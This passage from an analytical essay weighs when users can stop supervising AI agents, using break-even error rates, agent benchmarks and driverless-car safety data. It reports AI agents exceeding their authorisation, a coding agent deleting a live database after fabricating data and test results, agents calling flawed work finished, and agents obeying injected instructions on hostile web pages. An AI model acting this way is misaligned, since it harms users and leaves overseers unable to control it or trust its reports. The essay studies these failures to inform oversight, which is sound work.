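| α = 1.1, no loss above $500 | $56 | $104 | 4.9% |

The typical error costs about the same in every row, yet the acceptable error rate varies more than fivefold. To decide whether to stop supervising an agent, a user therefore needs to know how bad its errors can get, as well as how often it errs and what its errors usually cost.

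The last row shows that a spending limit of $500 on any one loss more than triples the break-even rate without making the agent more accurate. The household shopping agent described earlier, with its limit of $60 per order, could make errors on about 8.5% of orders before supervision was worth its cost. But spending limits don't reduce the damage from a leaked passport number or an email to the wrong person.

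Restricting what an agent can do may also reduce how often incidents occur. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) puts an agent's authority on a scale from 0 to 4 and assumes that the risk of an incident grows with the square of that level, so moving from level 2 to level 4 would quadruple the risk. The square is a modelling choice, but it is reasonable to assume that risk rises with authority, because an agent with more permissions has more ways to do damage.

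The model in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about heavy tails. It compares an agent with a chatbot that only gives advice and derives an "agency threshold", the success rate above which the agent is the better choice. The threshold is the chatbot's success rate plus the ratio of the agent's extra cost in time and interruptions to the average cost of a failure. An agent that saves time has a negative extra cost, so it can be somewhat less reliable than the chatbot and still be the better choice.

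Alpay and Alpay's conclusion that heavy tails "favor earlier agency" holds only if the agent is more reliable than the chatbot but costs more to use. Then a larger possible loss makes the extra reliability worth paying for. But people usually consider an agent because it saves effort at some risk. If an agent saves $5 per task but fails two percentage points more often, it is the better choice only when a failure costs less than $250. A heavier tail puts more tasks above that limit, which favours the chatbot.

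The threshold also assumes that a failure by either system costs the same. But if a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the user may notice before paying, while an agent may already have bought the ticket. Suppose the chatbot fails 1% of the time, the agent saves $8, and any failure costs $600. The agent may then fail up to 2.3% of the time. If the chatbot's failures cost only $20 because the user usually notices them, the agent's limit drops to 1.4%.

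### Losses to other people and losses a user can't afford

The user who decides whether to supervise an agent may not bear the full cost of its errors. If a bank refunds $500 of a $600 mistake, the user loses only $100, and the user's break-even error rate is 5%. For the user and the bank together, the break-even rate is still 0.83%. If the agent errs on 3% of bookings, a user who doesn't supervise it gains an average of $7 per booking, while the bank loses $15.

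It is often unclear who would bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Users who can't tell whether they will get a refund should count the full loss as the cost of an error. Refunds don't cover harm to people outside the transaction, such as a friend whose medical details the agent emails to a stranger.

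Huang and colleagues analyse this conflict between a worker and an employer. In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time while the worker succeeds 75% of the time. Some workers then gain by delegating with little or no checking, while the employer loses. A more capable AI can make this worse, because more workers who are poor at checking then delegate to it. In the model, paying workers for checks that the employer can observe reduces the problem. I don't know of an equivalent for consumers, whose supervision nobody sees.

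Large losses can also hurt people out of proportion to their dollar value. Losing $20,000 from savings of $25,000 is much worse than 20,000 people losing one dollar each. Economists often model this risk aversion with the logarithm of a person's wealth. For a user with $25,000, the transfer error then counts as a loss of about $40,000, and the break-even rate halves to about 0.012%. The $600 flight counts as $607, so its break-even rate barely changes. Risk aversion therefore matters mainly for losses that are large relative to what the user owns. A company that makes thousands of transfers can come closer to using the average dollar loss.

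### Errors over many steps

The break-even formula treats a task as a single event that goes right or wrong. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) instead divided office purchasing into steps and asked which steps an agent should take alone. They used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current one. Their data covered 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company's records.

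In one system, a person takes over a step if the records contain too few similar situations, too much money is involved, or the next action is too hard to predict. The system measures unpredictability in bits, where two bits is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely actions. The cost of a case is the sum of the cost of the agent's steps, the higher cost of the steps people handle, and a penalty for each of the agent's errors.

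With the limit at two bits, 72.2% of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could do so from start to finish. At 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%, so a company that counted steps would record about half the work as automated even though people were still involved in 93% of cases.

Pal and Bhattacharya then tested a simple simulated agent on later cases from the same records. Tightening the limit from two bits to 1.5 raised the share of cases that went entirely right with people's help from 49.6% to 55.6%, and raised the number of human steps per case from 2.26 to 3.02. If each human step costs $2, the stricter limit costs about $25 for every additional case that goes right, so it is worthwhile if a failed case costs more than that.

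Several assumptions weaken these figures. Pal and Bhattacharya count every step that a person handles as correct, so their catch rate is in effect 100%. They also count any action as wrong if it differs from what the company's staff did, even though other actions may have been acceptable. Their agent simply picks the most common next action, so its low success rate reflects how predictable purchasing is rather than what current AI agents can do.

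Their treatment of money is a bigger problem for anyone deciding when to stop supervising. The penalty for an error is the same however much money the error costs. The amount of money affects which steps go to a person, but on a logarithmic scale, so $20,000 counts only about three times as much as $30. In the examples above, the break-even rates for those two losses differ by a factor of almost 700.

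### Errors that come in clusters

An agent may be more likely to make an error just after making another, because it treats the first mistake as fact and builds on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this simply, by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. Reviewing only some actions can then be best, whereas without this effect the best policy is Deming's rule of reviewing everything or nothing. In the book's examples, the user should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, 8% when the harm is four fifths of that cost, and none when the harm is higher.

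The model is conceptual and assumes that review removes all the harm. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the expected harm has to reach two and a half times the cost of review before checking is worthwhile, even without clustering.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters of incidents in records of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. They used a Hawkes model, in which each incident raises the chance of further incidents by an amount that fades over time. In both datasets, models that included past incidents predicted new ones better than models that didn't. The evidence is still thin, because the test set of coding sessions contained only 52 incidents, with provisional labels. The results also don't show that booking or shopping errors cluster in the same way.

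They then simulated a project in which control could pass back and forth between a person and an AI, and trained a program to decide when to switch. The person was in control 0.9% of the time when each incident had half the baseline effect on later ones, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. The cost of human work mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. These figures come from simulated projects that started under AI control, and they don't show how much time people should spend on real agents.

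Users should therefore judge an agent by its current error rate, not its long-run average. Suppose an agent errs on 0.5% of flight bookings overall, but on 5% of those that follow an error. The average is low enough for the user to stop supervising, but right after an error the user should book by hand until the agent has recovered or someone has fixed the cause. Yan and colleagues cite a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to change it. The agent had already fabricated data and test results, which was reason enough to take away its access.

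Their program also penalises the square of sudden losses, so a loss ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. This makes it strongly risk-averse, the opposite of Pal and Bhattacharya's logarithmic scale. They keep the distribution of losses fixed, so a cluster brings more incidents without making any of them worse. By contrast, a web agent that has landed on a fake shop may do more damage with every step.

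The most important assumption is that the supervisor sees each incident as it happens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays would let incidents build up before anyone took over, and could make steady supervision more valuable. Silent errors cause this delay. A user who has stopped watching may learn of the first wrong booking only after the agent has made several more, so a user who plans to take over after an error needs a way to detect errors.

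## How reliable web agents are when measured

In the earlier examples, a user could stop supervising grocery orders at an error rate of 17%, flight bookings at 0.83% and bank transfers at 0.025%. Published scores for web agents vary widely. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a running list from a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, lists top scores of 99.19% on one benchmark of real websites and 33.3% on another.

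A user can't subtract either score from 100% and compare the resulting failure rate with a break-even rate. The benchmark's tasks may be shorter than the user's own. Each score is also an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time, and it counts a stalled page and a wrong purchase as equal failures.

### Long tasks and repeated tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Under these assumptions, an agent would have to make fewer than one error in about 6,000 steps before a user could stop watching it book flights.

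Real agents often do better than this compounding suggests because they can notice a wrong click and go back. If the agent corrects four out of five wrong steps, its success rate rises from 61% to 90%. More tasks also succeed when errors come in clusters, because the same number of errors falls on fewer tasks, although the tasks that fail may go badly wrong.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent repeats a task. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. A household that used such an agent to reorder its groceries every week would have a less than even chance of going eight weeks without an error.

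Benchmarks sometimes use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is over 99.99%. This measure is sensible when someone can try several answers and keep the one that works, as programmers do with code, but it is useless for buying plane tickets, because the user pays for every attempt.

Attempts at the same task are often not independent. An agent might always succeed at nine of ten kinds of errand and always fail at the tenth. Its average success rate and its pass^8 would both be 90%. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time makes as many errors in the long run, and the break-even formula gives the same result for both. But people can learn which kind of errand the consistent agent gets wrong and supervise only that kind.

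Suppose an agent gets 2% of flight bookings wrong, which is too many for the user to stop watching. If all the errors occur on multi-city trips, which make up 4% of bookings, the agent gets half of those wrong. The user can then book multi-city trips by hand and stop watching the rest. If the errors are spread evenly over all trips, the user has to keep watching every booking.

### Scores on browser benchmarks

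Steel's list includes these results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 tasks on 15 popular websites | 99.19% | browser-control, using Claude Fable 5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 websites | 97.0% | Browser Use Cloud |
| HealthAdminBench | 135 healthcare paperwork tasks in simulated systems | 51.9% | Claude Mythos 5, tied with Claude Opus 4.8 |
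| ClawBench | 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms | 33.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Steel warns against comparing scores across benchmarks because the tasks and grading differ, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to ignore. *ClawBench* (2026) focuses on tasks that change something, such as buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The agents work on live commercial sites, and the benchmark's software prevents real side effects.

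OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, near the top of the list, but only 6.5% on ClawBench, near the bottom, according to Steel. Some of that gap may come from the software around the model, which differed between the tests. The ClawBench scores are also dated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 33.3%, but Anthropic has since replaced it with much stronger models, so the best current agents would probably score well above that.

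Grading also explains some of the difference. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* site criticises WebVoyager for checking only whether an agent reached the right endpoint. ClawBench also checks what the agent submitted, so an agent that orders food to the wrong address fails. In a newer version with 130 tasks, one model reached the right final request in 63 tasks, but only 24 of those requests had the right contents. Checking only the endpoint would have given the model a score of 48% instead of 18%. In real use, many of the other 39 requests could have become silent errors, since a shop has no reason to reject a valid address that belongs to someone else.

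Current models do far better on office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only by clicking and typing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. The score gives partial credit for each correct item in the saved file, so the share of tasks finished without a mistake may be lower.

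These models lost most of their points on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%. Users can easily avoid such predictable failures by not giving the agent tasks that involve drawn lines. Some weaker models also failed repeatedly on the same items. For GPT-6.1 Terra and three lower-scoring models, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

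The agents were much worse at reporting their mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A user who relied on the agent's final message would have been warned in at most 51 cases, or about 13%. Most of the errors were misread values, which look the same as correct ones in a finished spreadsheet.

Artificial Analysis also gave the top models code tools instead of the browser. Their scores rose by two to three points, and each attempt cost between a third and a half as much. Where a shop or an office program offers a direct connection, a designer may therefore get fewer errors by bypassing the web page, although the user then has no page to watch.

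### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from success is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them. These are the main formulas:

| Dimension | Question | Formula |
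|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success rate after the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
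| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

Higher is better in every row, and 1 is perfect. A task that succeeds in all five runs has a consistency of 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. With only five runs, chance inflates the measure a little. A task whose success depended on a coin toss would still score 0.2 on average.

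Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. A user who is on call needs discrimination because the agent has to recognise which task is going wrong.

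The safety formula weights a mild violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a severe one at 1, so one severe violation in 100 tasks gives the same score, 0.99, as four mild ones. This fourfold range is very narrow for financial losses. In the examples above, a wrong bank transfer cost more than 600 times as much as a wrong grocery order. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe.

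Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

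Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while success rates rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

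Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats but were more sensitive to wording, though the latest ones had improved modestly. A user who stops watching an agent after it has handled "cancel my subscription" a few times can't be sure it will also handle "end my plan," even though the two requests mean the same thing.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A company could therefore publish a fairly accurate overall confidence figure for an agent that still fails to flag the tasks it is likely to get wrong.

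Newer models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. But when an agent makes purchases, users want to rule out wrong amounts before they stop checking.

The overall score is a poor guide to whether users can stop supervising an agent. Only a third of the consistency score measures whether the agent succeeds or fails consistently. The rest measures whether it takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of computing. An auditor may care about the order of clicks, but a user who receives the right groceries does not. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some dimensions matter less in some uses and advise readers to look at the individual measures.

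The researchers also note that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that different tools around the models could have produced different results. An AI model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models' output where possible, which could make the agents look more consistent than they are in products.

Models have improved since then, but newer tests still find inconsistency. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports on a study of 12 models over 53,100 runs, in which GPT-6 Astra came first. Even the best agents failed nearly four in ten tasks, and safety failures occurred in 15.7% of attempts. The contrast with the 98% on office work shows that a model's error rate depends on the tasks it is given.

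### Whether better models will be reliable anyway

One view is that separate measures of reliability are a distraction, and that developers should simply make the models better. An agent that succeeded at everything would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because models are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, a company can fix those failures or exclude the tasks, which it can't do if the agent fails at different tasks from run to run.

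The objection is stronger than their reply suggests, because even an imperfect agent's success rate limits how inconsistent it can be. If the average success rate is *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 80% success the minimum is 0.36, so the agent can still behave very erratically. At 98% the minimum is 0.92, and pass^8 is at least 84% however the failures are distributed.

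Harder benchmarks don't resolve the objection either, because users' errands don't get harder every year. Reordering the same detergent from the same shop is as easy as it was in 2024. A model that often fails at new research problems may be extremely reliable at a task like this, and better models will probably bring the failure rates on more such tasks below break-even.

When errors are expensive, even a capable agent needs a very high success rate before users can stop supervising it. An agent that makes 99.9% of bank transfers correctly still has four times the break-even error rate. That 99.9% would also apply only to the wording, websites and conditions of the test. And an agent can complete its task but do something the user never authorised, which a success rate doesn't measure.

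### Two tests of shopping agents

Visa (2026) released a benchmark in November in which 22 models from 12 developers helped customers buy things such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. Overall, the models passed 57.2% of runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

The customers did not reveal everything they wanted. In one scenario, a customer asks for help choosing a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to ask questions to learn the customer's budget, required video formats and gaming needs. To pass, it must uncover every requirement and buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none is suitable.

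Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, adds that another AI agent played the customer. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Wonder shared first place, passing 82.2% of their runs. A Claude agent passed 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Roberts describes 15 shopping trips per agent, but Visa says each agent made three attempts at each of 15 scenarios. The percentages fit Visa's account, since 82.2% is 37 out of 45 and can't be a score out of 15. The leaders therefore passed only three more runs than the Claude agent, a difference that could easily be chance.

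The 43% failure rate includes runs in which the agent bought nothing. According to Visa, 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, which is about 23% of all runs. In some of those, the model may have bought a suitable product by luck, without asking enough questions. The failed runs without a purchase wasted some of the customer's time but no money.

Even so, 23% is above the break-even rate for groceries, and mistakenly buying a television would cost more. If the best models' failures divided in the same way, those models would have made a wrong or unjustified purchase in about 10% of runs.

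The models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That rate would have been about 19% if every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if each model had either always passed or always failed each scenario. So the failures were partly concentrated in certain models and scenarios, but a customer who saw a model pass a scenario once could not count on it to pass again.

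The test mostly measures how well a model questions a customer about their requirements. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. The test doesn't yet cover checkout, payment or placing the order. A household agent that reorders items by product number would avoid most of the difficulty in Visa's scenarios, but it would still have to complete checkout.

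Visa has a commercial interest in the result. It sells products for purchases by AI agents, and its announcement presents them as an answer to the low trust in such purchases. The case for those products is strongest if shopping agents are promising but unreliable. Visa describes the benchmark as separate research for the whole industry and lets anyone replay the attempts, so outsiders can at least check how Visa graded them.

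Another test has attracted attention, though its evidence is weaker. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that agents fell short of their makers' claims. The story came from an August study by a company called Decodo. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the study in more detail.

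Decodo scored 45 agents from zero to two on each of ten functions. It first judged how clearly the vendors documented each function, then tried out some of the claims. Purchases and other transactions had the lowest average, 0.43 out of two. Six tools received full marks for transactions, so most of the other 39 must have scored zero. A zero may only mean that the vendor doesn't advertise the function, not that the agent performs it badly.

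The study doesn't provide an error rate, but it found that about half of the 35 tools whose vendors documented multi-step tasks had no documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. A buyer who intends to stop supervising a tool should check for that step before considering the tool's score.

### Overreach in successful tasks

Benchmarks usually check whether an agent did what the user asked, not whether it did anything else. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that separately measures whether agents exceed their instructions. They expanded 44 real cases of this into 286 tasks, in areas including travel, shopping and finance.

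Each task comes with an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, which an ordinary benchmark would count as a success, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

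The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools). The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, success and overreach were unrelated, so a user can't infer one from the other.

The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning made no significant difference overall. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a model's rate alone may not apply to the product someone uses.

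Zhang and colleagues go too far for everyday use when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. All the tasks are based on known cases of overreach, and each includes some pressure towards it, such as a misleading note or an obstacle. The test environment also made the forbidden action possible, while a real product might block it. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other overreach.

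Some of the overreach did almost no practical harm, such as when an agent archives a few unimportant emails though the user asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an error still damages the user's control and trust, but it would hardly count in the break-even calculation.

The agents were not reliably more careful when more was at stake. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance. Someone who catches an agent archiving emails without permission should therefore not assume that it would have stopped before deleting them.

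Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are clearer. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a hurried person might approve some.

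### Hostile web pages

Errors caused by attackers differ from ordinary errors, and a benchmark of non-malicious websites doesn't measure them. An agent could score 99% on such a benchmark and still follow instructions on the first malicious page it visits. Rabanser and colleagues also left attacks out of their measurements.

Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the pressure to overreach came from a malicious instruction hidden in the environment, and in the other it came from an ordinary circumstance. The agents overreached in 17.6% of the runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% of the runs without them. With malicious instructions, the rate ranged from 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.9% for GLM 5.3.

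Hostile pages may be at least as dangerous as ordinary misunderstandings. Misunderstandings lead to random unwanted actions, many of which do little harm, but an attacker will prefer an action that benefits them. The benchmark also used the same attacks on every model, while a real attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a particular model follows it.

The risk to a user depends on how often the agent encounters an attack and how often it obeys. If one task in 500 leads to a hostile page and the agent obeys 17.6% of the time, about one task in 2,800 (0.035%) goes wrong for this reason. That rate would barely matter for a grocery order with a spending limit, but for a task that could cost the user $20,000, it is above the break-even rate before counting ordinary errors.

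Both numbers change over time because attackers adapt. If an attack works on a popular agent, the attacker can put it on many more pages, and users of that agent will suffer the same error at about the same time.

Some experienced users keep watching even agents that work well. Willison (2025), a software developer, asked Claude's browser agent to find a setting in an online account, and it found the right one. Willison called the experience very positive but still "watched what it was doing here like a hawk" because of the risk of prompt injection.

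Most people cannot look up the rate of overreach or successful attacks for the product they use. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 agents, found that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Developers published far more about their agents' capabilities.

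## How much testing shows that an agent is reliable enough

Developers publish little about how often their agents make mistakes, so anyone deciding whether to stop supervising one needs tests. How many they need depends on the break-even error rate, which was 0.83% for the flight booking in the earlier example and 0.025% for the bank transfer.

### The rule of three

An agent that gets 1% of its tasks wrong, at random, has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without an error, so 100 error-free tasks are weak evidence that an agent's error rate is below 1%. The chance of completing 300 tasks without an error is only 4.9%, so a tester who sees 300 error-free tasks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

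If an agent's error rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* such tasks without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent whose error rate is exactly at that limit would still pass the test about 5% of the time.

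Grocery orders, with a break-even rate of 17%, need about 17 runs without a failure. Flight bookings need 360, and bank transfers need 12,000. A household that orders groceries every week can collect its own evidence in four months. Someone who books ten flights a year would need 36 years, so travellers have to rely on other people's tests.

Errors during the test raise the number of runs:

| Errors seen | Flight bookings needed | Bank transfers needed |
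|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 570 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 930 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 2,040 | 68,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 360 bookings, sees one error and then extends the test to 570 gives the agent two chances to pass, which raises the risk of approving an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

A short test also rejects many good agents. An agent that gets one booking in 240 wrong is twice as reliable as the flight requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 360 bookings without an error. To pass nine times out of ten, it could make only about one error in 3,400 bookings. A longer test that tolerates a few errors would reject fewer good agents, but it costs more to run.

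Rare, severe errors need a separate count. If one kind of flight error, such as giving passport and bank details to a fake airline, costs $50,000, the break-even rate for that error alone is about 0.01%. Showing that an agent meets this rate takes 30,000 clean runs, so 360 clean bookings are almost no evidence that it does.

### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. The rule of three gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to drive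 that far.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, testers would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take nearly nine billion miles at the same rate. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that existing fleets would need decades or even centuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before companies released the cars.

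Companies therefore also had to use other evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that its system is safe enough to release. In one simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

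### What driverless cars have shown since

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. This benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
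|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even a cautious estimate, calculated as in the table of test runs above, gives about 86% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

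The reduction is much smaller for some types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of injury crashes involving its cars.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation above, but that distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

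Waymo is judging its own product, though it publishes the data for others to check. The latest peer-reviewed version, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

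Some of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and covers cities with little snow. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober, careful driver probably gets a smaller reduction in risk than the table shows.

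*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

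IIHS criticises the federal crash data because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies in the study. They also had to separate minor scrapes from more serious crashes, and judged only 22% of 736 reports serious enough for a person to call the police.

Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. On 22 January 2026, the company began removing the employees who rode in its robotaxis as safety monitors. In July it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if there were no crashes over that distance, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below about eight per million miles. IIHS's figures imply that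 human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports over nearly two million miles to the end of September. Three happened each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one crash put someone in hospital.

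That is about 12 crashes per million miles. If the police would normally have heard about all of them, Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers. If they would have heard about only 22%, the robotaxis crashed about a third less often. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the reporting rules now exclude more minor incidents, but the count alone doesn't show whether the robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers.

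Tesla has far too few driverless miles to support a claim about serious injuries. Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla does most of its driverless driving, is 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. Showing a lower rate would take about 18 million miles without a serious crash, or 28 million with one. Tesla could drive that far fairly soon. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in their best week.

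In September, Tesla began commercial service with a new vehicle, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months but doesn't give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA (2026) is evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. A crash rate would not reveal such speeding, because a car could speed for a long time without crashing.

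### Why clean runs show less for web agents

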